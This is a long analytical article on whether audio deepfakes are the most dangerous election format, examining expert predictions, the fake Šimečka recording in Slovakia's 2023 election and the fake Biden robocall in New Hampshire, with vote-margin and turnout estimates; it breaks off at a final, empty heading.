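# The prediction that audio deepfakes would be the most dangerous election format

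## What did experts predict about cloned voices, and why?

In 2023 and 2024, several specialists in faked media warned that AI imitations of politicians' voices could harm elections more than faked video. Two cases became the standard evidence for this warning. In September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a fake recording spread in which the party leader Michal Šimečka seemed to plan to rig the vote. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which a fake copy of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary.

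A deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. A voice clone is an AI copy of one person's voice that can be made to say anything. An audio deepfake is a fake recording made with a voice clone, with no moving picture of the speaker. It may still circulate as a video file that shows a photograph of the politician while the voice plays. The Biden fake was a robocall, an automated call that plays a recorded message to many phone numbers.

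### How people clone a voice

In January 2024, Hany Farid, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who builds tools for detecting fakes, described two voice-cloning methods in Scientific American's *AI Audio Deepfakes Are Quickly Outpacing Detection*. In text-to-speech, the user uploads a sample of the target's voice to a commercial service, types a script, and gets convincing audio back within seconds. In speech-to-speech, the user speaks the words and the software converts them into the target's voice. Speech-to-speech suits anyone faking an angry or careless remark, because it keeps the speaker's intonation. Farid said the process required one to two minutes of sample audio, about $5 a month, and no technical skill.

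The start-up ElevenLabs opened a test version of its voice platform to the public only in January 2023. According to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy* (2023), the platform needed a few minutes of sample audio, and users were soon sharing fake clips of Hillary Clinton and Bill Gates. The amount of audio needed to clone a voice has since fallen. By April 2024 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact was citing a researcher's figure of 15 seconds, and in December 2025 Fortune (2025) put it at a few seconds.

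The services' own safeguards did little to stop political use. In *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tried to get six popular tools to produce specified false statements in the voices of well-known politicians. The group judged the result convincing in 80% of its 240 attempts.

### Who said what

The idea predates both famous cases. Salon's *Beware the audio deepfake* (September 2020) called such fakes "far more damaging politically than video" in its headline. The article drew on a podcast about sound, and few people took up the point until the tools became cheap.

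Farid's own statements were narrower. In September 2023, in Roll Call's *AI deepfakes in campaigns may be detectable, but will it matter?*, he called the quality of cloned voices "shocking" and said computers alone could not yet produce a video that would fool the eye. His February 2024 claim concerned one kind of recording, the "hot mic" fake, which imitates a politician caught talking near a live microphone. Biometric Update's *Election year starting to show cracks from “nuclear” disruption of deepfakes* reports his view that these fakes could be even more compelling than faked video. Farid explained that the listener hears only the voice and sees no mouth moving, and "it sounds like you're eavesdropping on them." That August, he discussed the coming US election in a written debate with Chris McIsaac of the R Street Institute, a think tank, published as *Will AI-Generated Misinformation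 Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?* (Farid and McIsaac, 2024). He listed robocalls beside fake photographs, bots and bogus video, without ranking audio first, and warned readers not to fix on AI because a crudely trimmed clip can deceive just as well.

The best-known wording comes from *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*, a guide for reporters that the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) published in early 2024. According to the guide, "media manipulation investigators" believed fake audio "could emerge as an even bigger threat" to elections than fabricated video. Two of the people it interviewed gave reasons. Shirin Anlen manages a rapid response project at Witness, a human rights organisation that helps journalists check suspicious clips. The guide paraphrases her impression that no kind of fake is easier to produce or harder to detect than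 audio. Olga Yurkova, cofounder of the Ukrainian fact-checking organisation StopFake, said that audio deepfakes "can pose a significant threat" and are cheaper to create than deepfake video.

Henry Ajder, who advises technology companies on deepfakes, is often cited alongside these experts, but he warned about every format. He told the Financial Times, in *The rising threat to democracy of AI-powered disinformation*, that worries about elections had been "overblown" until 2023, when the technology became realistic, efficient and accessible at the same time.

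None of these statements contains the words "most dangerous". The superlatives are mostly in headings: "Chief Threat" in the GIJN guide, and "among the most compelling and dangerous" above Farid's remarks in Biometric Update. A few named people came close. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US policy group, said in an AFP report of February 2024, *Audio deepfake fuels US election disinformation fears*, that for voter suppression "audio is the biggest vulnerability". At the start of that year, two veterans of digital campaigning, Alexandra Lindsay and Greg Dale, predicted in The Information that AI audio would cause "far more disruption than photos and videos". In April, Microsoft's threat analysts wrote in *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election* (2024) that audio manipulations had "consistently been more impactful on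 audience perceptions" than video. The head of that team, Clint Watts, repeated the ranking in September, according to The Washington Times (2024).

Those who ranked audio as the most dangerous format were often calm about AI and elections overall. Lindsay and Dale argued that an AI "election apocalypse" was unlikely in 2024. They expected at least one high-profile case in a local race, and more that nobody would notice. Microsoft's analysts had found that fake news stories with a stolen media logo drew several times more views and shares than any fully synthetic video they had assessed. If video has hardly fooled anyone, it is a modest claim that audio is more dangerous than video, but most later summaries left out that context.

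### Four claims and the grounds for them

The warning combines four claims: that fake audio is easier to make than fake video, harder to detect, harder to debunk, and more damaging to elections. Detecting a fake means telling it from a real recording, either by ear or with software. Debunking it means convincing the public that it is fake, which takes evidence, time and an audience. Damage is measured by electoral effect, the change in votes or turnout that a fake causes, regardless of how many people heard it. The first three claims could all be true and the fourth false, because an easily made, convincing clip that nobody can disprove will still not change votes or turnout if its listeners have already made up their minds.

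The low cost of voice cloning supports the first claim directly, and in early 2024 nobody seriously disputed it. Microsoft's analysts noted that a voice clone needs less computing power than a video, and that usable samples exist for far more people. This means more people can be impersonated. A county election official may have only a short announcement online, but that is enough to make a clone, and the public knows the official's voice much less well than a president's. Lindsay and Dale imagined a robocall on the day before a Republican primary for sheriff, in which a fake Donald Trump endorses one of the candidates. Trump does record real endorsement calls, and the town might have no newspaper left to check this one.

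Experts argued that fake audio is harder to detect than fake video because a listener has less to inspect. Anlen said that a glitch in the face may give away a fake video, while background noise, music and people talking over each other all make audio harder to analyze. Recognizing a fake voice often requires knowing how the person talks. In 2023, StopFake exposed a crude audio fake of Biden by playing it to native speakers of American English, who noticed the wrong vowel in "patriot". But Yurkova said that ordinary listening works mostly on low-quality fakes.

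Experts with laboratories also had trouble. In January 2024 Farid examined a recording in which a Maryland school principal seemed to make racist remarks. His software classified it as AI-generated, and a spectrogram, a picture of the sound's frequencies over time, showed signs of splicing at five points. He still called the finding only "likely". He said he could count on one hand the laboratories able to do such work reliably.

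Part of this argument has since weakened because it relied on flaws in the deepfake videos of the time. By December 2025, Fortune reported, video generators no longer produced the flicker and warping around the eyes and jawline that had served as forensic evidence.

A fake presented as a secret recording can be both harder to detect and more damaging. Roll Call opened its September 2023 article with an imagined leak, a muffled recording of a confused and then furious Biden that sounded as if it came from a phone in someone's pocket. Poor sound might otherwise arouse suspicion, but people expect it from a hidden microphone. A supposed leak also explains why nobody can name the source. And listeners tend to believe that politicians reveal their real opinions in private, so a contradiction with the public record can make the recording more convincing.

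Experts also thought cloned voices were dangerous because they could spread through private channels. Yurkova pointed to WhatsApp chats, and the GIJN guide cited robocalls aimed at older people who vote often. Microsoft's analysts said that crowds on social media are good at spotting fakes because someone notices something odd and says so, while a person alone on a phone call has nobody else to notice it. Lindsay and Dale added that US phone carriers cannot monitor and block illegal political robocalls in real time.

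"Private" has two meanings here. The Microsoft report is about where the audience hears the fake. Microsoft's own summary of the report, *Russian US election interference targets support for Ukraine after slow start*, says instead that fakes do better when they purport to come from a private setting. The Biden robocall reached people alone, on the phone. The Šimečka recording posed as a private conversation but spread on public platforms, where by the first argument the crowd should have caught it.

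The final reason was timing. The journalist Craig Silverman predicted in 2022 that elections would be most vulnerable to deepfakes in the last 48 hours, when campaigns and reporters have little time to answer. Farid made a related point on public radio in July 2023, in KUNC's *How real is the threat of AI deepfakes in the 2024 election*. He said that the half-life of a social media post is measured in minutes, so an analysis arrives after millions have seen the fake. Both men were talking about deepfakes of every kind, and a late video is as hard to answer in time as a late recording.

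Audio might still take longer to debunk than video, whatever the date, because many deepfake videos reuse genuine footage, and a checker who finds the original can prove the video is fake. StopFake did this with a fake address by a Ukrainian general that was built on a real video from the year before. A cloned voice reading a new script has no such original. Newsrooms cannot prove that a candidate never said something in private, and Full Fact does not quote detection software in its articles because it has found that the tools do not work consistently. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Sky News in 2024 that costly video fakes can be easier to debunk than audio, and less effective.

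### The evidence at the time

The only figure in circulation came from a Witness project that drew on about 40 experts, who analysed dozens of suspicious clips in its pilot period. The project chose six high-impact cases involving elections or human rights for deep investigation, and four were audio. Anlen said that share surprised the researchers. But six cases is a very small sample, and Witness mostly worked with fact-checkers who lacked their own detection tools. They had less reason to send it clips they could settle themselves. If audio is harder to detect, it will be over-represented in a sample like this even if it is no more common or harmful than video. The figure is consistent with the claim about detection but provides little evidence about the effect on votes.

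People also cited individual clips besides the two famous cases. Paul Vallas, a moderate Democrat, was running for mayor of Chicago in February 2023 when an account called "Chicago Lakefront News" posted a recording on Twitter. In it, a voice almost identical to his reminisced about days when "cops would kill, say, 17 or 18 civilians in their career" and nobody minded. Devine, O'Sullivan and Lyngaas write in *A fake recording of a candidate saying he'd rigged the election*, a 2024 CNN report, that the campaign denounced the post as fake, but that it had thousands of views before it disappeared. Vallas won the first round and lost the runoff to Brandon Johnson by four points. Asked whether the fake had made him lose, he answered "No", and then called it "a factor in a close election". No one measured its effect. A few thousand views is a small audience in a city of 2.7 million people, and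 Vallas described the clip as one part of a wider effort to misrepresent his record.

On 9 November 2023, two days before Armistice Day, an account called HJB News shared a fake recording in which London Mayor Sadiq Khan seemed to dismiss the remembrance events with an expletive and demand that a pro-Palestinian march take precedence. Full Fact notes that the voice says "this is a private conversation". The clip spread fast among far-right groups, and counter-protesters clashed with police on Armistice Day. In the BBC's *Sadiq Khan says fake AI audio of him nearly led to serious disorder*, Khan said the clip had inflamed the situation and "did sound a lot like me". How much it contributed is unclear, since the prime minister had already called the march disrespectful and the home secretary had wanted it cancelled.

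London was not voting that month, so the clip could not show an electoral effect, but it is better evidence about debunking. Khan and the police said the recording was not genuine. Jeremy Davis, who ran one of the larger accounts that had spread it, apologised for the mistake but told the BBC he still suspected Khan of holding such views. In April 2024, a month before the mayoral election, which Khan won, an excerpt was back on TikTok, and people were sharing it on Facebook with captions such as "Get this guy out of office in May".

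## Did the fake Šimečka recording change Slovakia's election?

Unlike the Khan clip, the Slovak recording came out just before a vote, but it very probably did not decide which party came first. It may have had a smaller effect, though nobody has measured one.

The election of 30 September 2023 was mainly a contest between Smer, which won, and Progressive Slovakia. Smer, the party of former prime minister Robert Fico, promised to end military aid to Ukraine. Michal Šimečka's Progressive Slovakia was pro-European and wanted the aid to continue.

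### From Telegram to Facebook

The fake was a video lasting two minutes and 13 seconds. It showed still photographs of Šimečka and Monika Tódová, an investigative reporter at the newspaper Denník N, while two cloned voices discussed rigging the vote. The false Šimečka talked about buying votes in Roma settlements. The false Tódová asked how she would get her own payment, and whether she would "win" it in a raffle. The sound was poor, and the video had subtitles.

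The International Press Institute, a press freedom organisation, reconstructed the day with the German newspaper taz. According to its metadata, the file was created at 10:04 on Thursday 28 September. At 12:05 Štefan Harabin, a pro-Kremlin former justice minister, forwarded the video to his Telegram channel from a hidden private account called "Gabika Ha". Just after 15:00 Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on Facebook, where it reached its largest audience.

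Denník N called the video a hoax at 15:58, less than an hour after Marček's post but almost four hours after Harabin's. The police published a general warning about manipulated recordings at 16:41. Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, reports that the news agency AFP, which checks facts for Facebook's owner Meta, began work at 15:45 and published its analysis shortly before 22:00. Its fact-checker, Robert Barca, knew of no affordable and reliable software for the job. He consulted outside experts and pointed to passages where the intonation was unnatural.

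Šimečka dismissed the recording as "colossal, blatant stupidity". Tódová also found it ridiculous at first. According to The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023), she took it seriously when friends told her that their university-educated colleagues believed it and were sharing it.

Slovak law imposes an election silence, a ban on campaigning that in 2023 covered the last 48 hours before the vote. Denník N and AFP published specific denials during the silence, although The Dial writes that neither the media nor the government could publish specific statements about the fake. The police warning did not name Šimečka. The rule made debunking harder, but it may also have kept the recording out of the mainstream news, where far more people would have heard of it.

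The platforms responded unevenly. Daniel Milo, who ran the interior ministry's centre against hybrid threats, told Devine and colleagues that TikTok and YouTube deleted copies, while Facebook deleted some, labelled others false and left others alone. Telegram kept the video up. According to Vumetric's *Deepfake Election Interference in Slovakia* (2023), Meta's policy on manipulated media covered faked video but not faked audio. Facebook could still label posts that AFP had rated false, and it labelled Marček's the same day. He had not taken it down by November.

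A second fake of Šimečka's voice was already circulating, in which he seemed to promise a large rise in the price of beer. According to an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, the clip dates from 26 September and the supposed rise was 70 to 100 percent. It came out before the pre-election silence began, so the party could answer it freely, and Šimečka replied with a Facebook video of himself (Sybera, 2023, *Digital propaganda revolution dominates Slovak election campaign*). Ján Hargaš, who handled disinformation for the party, thought the beer clip would bring out voters who wanted to stop the increase. The far-right party Republika also posted videos with AI imitations of Šimečka and President Zuzana Čaputová, but these carried a statement that the voices were fictitious, according to another report in the database.

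### Who made it?

Nobody has identified who made the recording. Harabin had forwarded material from "Gabika Ha" 27 times before, which makes an accidental share unlikely, but he told reporters he did not remember posting the video. In January 2024 the prosecutor's office declined to open an investigation.

Milo suspects that Russia was behind the fake. On the day it appeared, Sergei Naryshkin, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, accused the United States of manipulating the Slovak election in favour of Progressive Slovakia, and named Šimečka. The next evening Harabin suggested on Russian state television that the election was rigged. Soon afterwards Milo told Denník N that he could not prove a connection. By February 2024 he had told CNN that he believed the fake was "part of a wider influence campaign by Russia". In the same report Janis Sarts, who directs a NATO-accredited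 research centre on strategic communications, said that no known evidence showed a Russian origin, though he too noted that the two stories matched.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because claims of a rigged election were already common in Slovakia. Milo's own centre had been tracking them since the start of 2023, and Smer and Republika both used the theme in their campaigns. A domestic forger would also have had good reason to choose that subject.

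### How many people heard it?

Published estimates run from tens of thousands of listeners to hundreds of thousands of people who saw a post. They count different things.

| Estimate | What it counts | How it was obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Over 13,000 | Views on Harabin's Telegram channel | Telegram's own counter, as Kőváry Sólymos reports |
| About 50,000 | Views of Marček's Facebook posts | Platform statistics, from the same investigation |
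| Over 100,000 | Views on Facebook | Barca's figure, from his fact-checking work for Meta |
| About 30,000 | Views of one Instagram post | Barca |
| "Hundreds of thousands" | People who saw posts containing the audio | Milo's estimate in Devine and colleagues, with no stated method |

The first four figures count views, not people. The Dial reports Barca's 100,000 views as 100,000 people, but one person can watch twice, and some viewers will have stopped after a few seconds or seen the video with a "false" label on it. But the counts also leave out chain emails and closed groups, and Milo called what his centre had caught "just the tip of the iceberg". Kőváry Sólymos also searched Facebook with CrowdTangle, Meta's monitoring tool, and found only about 20 relevant posts in the last week of September, some of them debunking the fake. The tool did not cover ordinary personal profiles, through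 which the video mainly spread.

Milo's figure is therefore not absurd, and the true audience may well have been larger than the counters show. But the figure is one official's guess, and people can see a post without listening to the recording.

### Did Šimečka lead and then lose?

The polls do not support the usual account that Šimečka was ahead before the fake came out, though he did lose afterwards. Six firms finished their last surveys between 24 and 26 September, and four of them had Smer in front.

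| Survey | Smer (%) | Progressive Slovakia (%) | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANEP, 17–25 September | 22.6 | 16.1 | Smer by 6.5 |
| Focus, 22–26 September | 18.0 | 16.6 | Smer by 1.4 |
| Ipsos, 22–25 September | 20.6 | 19.8 | Smer by 0.8 |
| Median, 25–26 September | 19.8 | 19.3 | Smer by 0.5 |
| AKO, 20–26 September | 17.7 | 18.0 | Progressive Slovakia by 0.3 |
| NMS, 21–24 September | 19.4 | 19.7 | Progressive Slovakia by 0.3 |
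| Focus exit poll, 30 September | 21.9 | 23.5 | Progressive Slovakia by 1.6 |
| Median exit poll, 30 September | 19.1 | 20.0 | Progressive Slovakia by 0.9 |
| Official result | 22.9 | 18.0 | Smer by 5.0 |

With about 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on the gap between two parties of this size is close to four points, so a lead of 0.3 points doesn't show which party was ahead. Pinkas (2024), in *Beyond Imagining*, a review by the security company Check Point, gives the Ipsos numbers as the final polls. Observers at the time were not astonished by the winner. Deloy (2023) wrote for the Robert Schuman Foundation, in *Robert Fico's Direction-Social Democracy (Smer-SD) leads the general elections*, that Smer had come first as the polls forecast, though by more than expected. The US-based National Democratic Institute called the victory "not entirely unexpected" in *Slovakia's September 2023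 Election* (2023).

The story of a lost lead probably comes from the two exit polls, which put Progressive Slovakia ahead on election night before the count put it five points behind. The gap between the polls and the count doesn't measure the fake's effect, because exit polls ask people how they have just voted. The recording had been spreading for two days by the election on 30 September, so the exit polls already reflected any votes it had changed. The usual explanation for the polling error is that Smer's supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters.

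It is better to compare the result with the polls taken before the fake appeared. Progressive Slovakia finished only 0.3 points below its average in the six final surveys, while Smer finished 3.3 points above its own. If the recording had driven many voters away from Šimečka, his party should have fallen well short of its polls, unless it was gaining other voters at the same time. Smer's extra votes could plausibly have come from supporters of Republika and the populist party Sme Rodina, which together finished about five points below their poll averages. Some of those supporters may have switched to Smer to avoid wasting a vote on a party that might miss the 5% threshold. However, these are net figures, so they don't show how many voters moved from one party to another.

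The law also bans new polls during the election silence, so no survey measured opinion between the appearance of the fake and the vote. The last interviews took place on 26 September, before a televised debate between Fico, Šimečka and Peter Pellegrini, leader of the third-placed party, Hlas. Many voters also made up their minds after those interviews. The Dial says that 30 percent were undecided a week before the recording. Any difference between the last polls and the result therefore combines any effect of the fake with the effects of the debate, late decisions and ordinary polling error, and no later analysis of the polls can separate them.

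### How many votes would it have taken?

The state election commission's official record, *Zápisnica Štátnej komisie pre voľby a kontrolu financovania politických strán o výsledku* (2023), gives Smer 681,017 votes and Progressive Slovakia 533,136, a margin of 147,881.

To deny Progressive Slovakia first place by changing people's votes, the recording would have had to switch at least 73,941 of them from Progressive Slovakia to Smer. Each switch moves the margin by two, because one party loses a vote and the other gains it. If the recording instead affected turnout, by keeping Progressive Slovakia's supporters at home or bringing out Smer's, it would have had to influence at least 147,882 people, because each moves the margin by only one.

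The recording had about 143,000 counted views on Telegram, Facebook and Instagram. If it affected only whether people voted, even one changed decision per view would have been slightly too few to change the result. For vote switching to change the result, more than half of the views would have had to come from different Šimečka supporters who believed the recording and switched to his main opponent.

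Milo's estimate allows for a larger effect, but not one large enough to change the result. If, for example, 300,000 people heard the recording and they were a cross-section of the electorate, about a fifth of them, or roughly 60,000, would have been inclined to vote for Progressive Slovakia. That is too few to close the gap even if all of them had switched. If one in ten of the party's would-be voters who heard it had switched, an enormous effect for a single clip, the recording would have needed an audience of about 3.6 million voters, more than the roughly three million people who voted. The followers of Harabin and Marček were also hardly a cross-section, since few of them can have been planning to vote for Šimečka.

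Coming first would not have settled who governed, because a majority in the Slovak parliament takes 76 of the 150 seats. Fico's Smer won 42 and formed a government with Pellegrini's Hlas (27) and the nationalist SNS (10). The Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Electoral Bulletins of the European Union* calls their 79 seats a narrow majority. But Progressive Slovakia (32), Hlas and two smaller parties had 82 seats between them, so Hlas could choose between the two coalitions, and it chose Fico's. Coming first earned Fico the first invitation to form a government, which surely helped, but Hlas could have made the same choice if he had come second.

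The coalition depended on a much smaller margin, the roughly 18,600 votes by which SNS cleared the 5% threshold. If SNS had missed the threshold, the other parties would have split its seats proportionally, leaving Smer and Hlas with around 73 seats, short of a majority. A fake with an audience of 100,000 or more could conceivably move that many voters. There is no sign that this one did, since SNS won 5.6%, close to its 5.7% average in the final polls.

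### Arguments for and against an effect

De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, argue that calling this the first election swung by deepfakes ignores most of what was happening in Slovakia. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the vote, after years of infighting that ended in the cabinet's collapse. Almost four in five regarded Russia as their traditional Slavic brother. The war in Ukraine had brought energy worries and large numbers of refugees, and 69% of people thought refugees received preferential treatment. Fico's message appealed to views many voters already held. De Nadal and Jančárik also attribute his poor showing in the exit polls to distrustful supporters who would not cooperate with pollsters.

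Their evidence on distrust can support either side. More than half the population already believed false stories about election manipulation, and they write that it is hard to imagine "more fertile ground for the deepfake". This distrust would have made the recording easy to believe. But it also means that many people who believed the recording already thought the election was crooked, and most of them presumably would not have voted for Šimečka anyway.

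De Nadal and Jančárik warn against dismissing the fake. Researchers who find that few people consume misinformation mostly study public platforms and countries where trust in the news is higher, and they cannot see private messages. Even a small group can have a large influence on politics. De Nadal and Jančárik were also troubled that prominent politicians had passed off a fake as real while claiming to believe it, although Fico stayed silent about the recording.

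Afifi's *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* makes the most direct argument for an effect, contending that the recording played a key role in bringing disenchanted voters out for Fico. This is a better hypothesis than that the recording converted many voters, because it fits the audience that Harabin and Marček had and is compatible with polls in which Smer gained late while Progressive Slovakia barely moved. But Afifi calls the analysis speculative and hypothetical because the data were lacking, and mobilisation alone would have had to bring out about 148,000 extra Smer voters to change the winner.

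In *Wybrane przykłady dezinformacji podczas kampanii wyborczej do Rady Narodowej Republiki Słowackiej*, a Polish study of disinformation throughout the campaign, Żarna (2024) asserts that it affected the result but says nobody can determine how much. Šimečka similarly told CNN there was no way to know whether the fake had altered the outcome, but "it probably had some effect."

His party's vice-president, Tomáš Valášek, disagreed. In a Times report of October 2023, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, he said the party's own analysis suggested that it had done better than Smer among people who decided in the last days. If the recording was meant to discourage the party's voters, he said, "it just hasn't had that effect". The analysis is private, so outsiders can't check it. Still, Valášek played down the forgery's effect even though a losing party has an obvious motive to blame one.

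Later survey research has explained the result without the recording. In *A Narrow Path to Victory*, Haughton, Cutts and Rybář (2025) use a survey they commissioned for the days after the election, and credit Smer's win to its message of strong leadership and to policies aimed at particular groups of voters. This does not rule out a small effect from the recording. To find one, researchers would have needed to ask voters whether they heard it before voting, or to compare precincts where it spread widely with similar ones where it did not. No such study appears to exist.

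### How the story changed in the retelling

Much of the case's reputation rests on inaccurate accounts. In February 2024, Hany Farid wrote in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *This Month in Generative AI* about a "last-minute and dramatic shift" in a presidential election in October, with Šimečka about four points ahead 48 hours before the vote and Fico winning by five. The election was parliamentary and took place in September. None of the six final polls showed Šimečka's party more than 0.3 points ahead, so the nine-point swing Farid described never happened. He did add that it was impossible to say exactly how much the audio had affected the outcome.

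Other outlets made stronger claims in their headings than in their reporting. The Dial's subheading states that a digitally altered video "swung a recent national election", but the article says nobody can measure its influence for certain. The Times report put Smer "several points behind" in the exit polls, but the gaps were 1.6 and 0.9 points. Even De Nadal and Jančárik, who set out to correct the story, write in their introduction that Šimečka lost "despite leading in the polls".

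## Did the fake Biden robocall keep New Hampshire voters at home?

The New Hampshire case is much better documented than the Slovak one, because investigators identified the man who ordered the fake and obtained his emails and the call logs. The numbers show that the call could not have changed the winner of the primary. It may have kept some people at home, probably hundreds at most, but nobody seems to have checked whether it did.

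### Who made the call, and how

On the evening of Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before the primary, thousands of New Hampshire phones received a message in Joe Biden's voice. It called a supposed Republican scheme "a bunch of malarkey", a favourite phrase of Biden's, and told listeners: "It's important that you save your vote for the November election." It said that voting on Tuesday would only help the Republicans elect Donald Trump. The advice was false, since people who vote in a primary can vote again in November.

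The caller ID was also false, showing the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was running a campaign to get voters to write in Biden's name on the ballot. The message ended by telling people to call that number if they wanted no more calls.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant whose firm specialises in turning out voters, ordered the call. The Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, fined him, and its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) reconstructs the weekend from his emails. On Saturday morning Kramer sent a script to Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans street magician who knew some AI tools. Carpenter used ElevenLabs' software and returned two versions just over an hour later. Kramer's father paid Carpenter $150. Carpenter told NBC News that the fake had cost $1 and taken under 20 minutes to make, and Kramer put his own total spending at $500.

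Voice Broadcasting, a Texas robocall company, dialled the numbers using its affiliate Life Corporation's equipment. A third company, Lingo Telecom, put 3,978 of the calls onto the public phone network. According to the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024), Lingo wrongly gave them the highest rating in the US caller ID system, which certifies that a caller has the right to use the number displayed. Other phone companies were then less likely to block the calls or mark them as suspicious.

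Kramer said he wanted to send a wake-up call about AI, not to influence the result (Fortune, 2024). Some evidence supports him. He told investigators he chose Sullivan's number partly because of her media contacts, and that he knew she "would blow it up". But on Monday morning he texted Carpenter a news story with the word "Shhhhhhh". Carpenter says Kramer told him nobody could trace the call and asked him to delete their emails. Kramer admitted his role five weeks after the call, and only after Carpenter had gone to NBC News.

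Kramer had also worked for Dean Phillips, a Minnesota congressman who was challenging Biden in the primary. NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* reports that the Phillips campaign denied any involvement. Kramer said he had been hired to get Phillips on the ballot in New York and Pennsylvania, and that the campaign "had no idea" about the call.

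### How many people got it?

The best count is 9,581 calls, which Life Corporation gave the FCC in response to a subpoena.

Higher figures come mostly from the first weeks. Rogers (2024) wrote in *NH attorney general, FCC trace AI robocalls impersonating Biden back to Texas* that the calls reached roughly 20,000 people. A task force of state attorneys general said it had reviewed more than 20,000 calls from the false number, according to Spectrum News 13 (2024). On the same day, the state attorney general was still working out the total and quoted an outside estimate of 5,000 to 25,000 (New Hampshire Department of Justice, *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update*, 2024). Kramer had ordered about 25,000 calls, but the last one went out at 7:12 p.m., an hour and a half before he had planned to finish.

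According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Order* (2025), the voters who later sued claimed a larger number, 13,235 calls handled by Lingo alone, which the FCC did not verify. That number is still in dispute.

These are all counts of calls placed. No public record shows how many people answered, or how many listened long enough to hear the advice to save their vote. Kramer asked Voice Broadcasting to play the message to answering machines as well as people, so it may have reached most of the homes dialled.

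### How quickly did the fake come apart?

A man who had just received the call rang Sullivan at about 6:17 p.m., two minutes after the calls were scheduled to start. By eight o'clock she had received ten more calls from unfamiliar numbers. She reported the fake to the attorney general on Monday morning, when it was already in the news. The White House confirmed that day that Biden had not recorded it. In *Voter Suppression Robocall Complaint to Election Law Unit* (2024), the New Hampshire Department of Justice told voters to disregard the message entirely. All this happened before the polls opened on Tuesday.

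Specialists had feared that a person alone on the phone would have nobody to point out a fake. In New Hampshire, the false caller ID showed a real person's number that recipients could call back, and she was one of the people best placed to raise the alarm. A forger who wanted to avoid exposure would have used a dead number. The correction was also simple, because the White House could speak for Biden and anyone could look up the rule on voting in both the primary and the general election. It is still unclear how many recipients heard the correction in time.

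Hany Farid judged the quality of the cloned voice "quite low", but the recipients whose accounts appear in the League of Women Voters' *First Amended Complaint* (2024) thought it sounded like Biden. They realised the call was fake because of what it said, not how it sounded. Gail Huntley believed it was his real voice and at first assumed that someone had taken his words out of context. James Fieseher took it for a campaign call and listened for 15 to 20 seconds, until the voice urged him not to vote. Nancy Marashio and Patricia Gingrich also recognised the voice but knew that the message was wrong.

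Fieseher, Marashio and Gingrich all voted, but they are a poor sample. Two of them belonged to the League of Women Voters, a civic group that helps people vote, and Gingrich also chaired her town's Democrats. Anyone who believed the call and stayed home had less reason to come forward, and may still not know it was fake.

### What can turnout tell us?

Biden won with more than 79,000 write-in votes, according to NHPR's *How write-in votes broke down in the 2024 NH primary* (2024). Citizens Count's *2024 NH Presidential Primary* gives him 64% of the Democratic vote and Phillips 20%. These figures imply that about 123,000 people voted in the Democratic primary and Biden won by roughly 54,000 votes.

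That turnout looks low compared with 2016 but not with 2012. In 2016, when the race for the nomination was open, Bernie Sanders alone received about 152,000 votes, more than all the Democrats of 2024 combined. Biden received more votes than Barack Obama did as a sitting president in 2012, according to the Granite Post, which called the 2024 turnout high. The Concord Monitor (2024) reported from a partial count that no primary candidate had ever received as many write-in votes as Biden.

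The 2024 primary was too unusual for any of these comparisons to isolate the call's effect. At Biden's request, the Democratic National Committee (DNC) had taken away New Hampshire's traditional early place in the calendar. The state voted early anyway, and the DNC threatened not to seat its delegates at the party convention, though it later dropped the threat. Biden did not campaign there or appear on the ballot, so his supporters had to write in his name. Independents could instead vote in the Republican contest between Donald Trump and Nikki Haley. Any of these circumstances could have affected turnout more than a single robocall would.

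The dispute also lowered the stakes. Phillips was a long shot for the nomination, and local Democrats had organised the write-in campaign to spare Biden an embarrassing result (WHYY, *Biden wins the New Hampshire primary*, 2024). A successful fake would have made his win look weaker. But the dispute may have made the message easier to believe, because Biden was already ignoring the primary.

### How many votes could the call have cost?

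Multiplying the 9,581 calls by three shares gives a rough estimate of how many voters the robocall kept at home. These are the share of recipients who heard the message, the share of those listeners who had intended to vote in the Democratic primary, and the share of those would-be voters who stayed home because of the call. Nobody has measured any of these shares, so the percentages below are assumptions chosen to cover a wide range.

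| Scenario | Heard the message | Had intended to vote | Stayed home because of it | Votes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 40% | 2% | 23 |
| Middle | 50% | 50% | 10% | 240 |
| High | 80% | 80% | 25% | 1,533 |
| Ceiling | 100% | 100% | 100% | 9,581 |

The high scenario is hard to believe, since it requires a quarter of intending voters to obey a strange call that the news had exposed by the next day. Even then, the lost votes would equal about 3% of Biden's lead. At the ceiling, where he loses a vote for every call, the loss is still less than a fifth of his lead.

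Biden would still have won under other assumptions about the call's effect. If every call had reached a household of two Biden voters and kept both at home, he would have lost 19,162 votes. If Voice Broadcasting had placed all 25,000 calls and each had switched one voter from Biden to Phillips, his lead would have shrunk by 50,000 votes.

The same call could matter in a close race, since a loss of 240 votes is enough to decide some local elections, and a caller with more money could dial far more numbers. The method is worth taking seriously for that reason, but the New Hampshire case does not show that it works.

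Researchers could probably improve on this estimate by comparing turnout between the people on Kramer's list who got the call and those who didn't. If the list was as long as his order, some 15,000 of the numbers on it never got the call. Official records show who voted, though not for whom. If the order of dialling was unrelated to people's voting habits, the comparison would be close to an experiment. With groups of that size, researchers could detect a drop in turnout of about two percentage points, or some 190 voters among those called. No one appears to have published such a comparison.

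### What did the cloned voice add?

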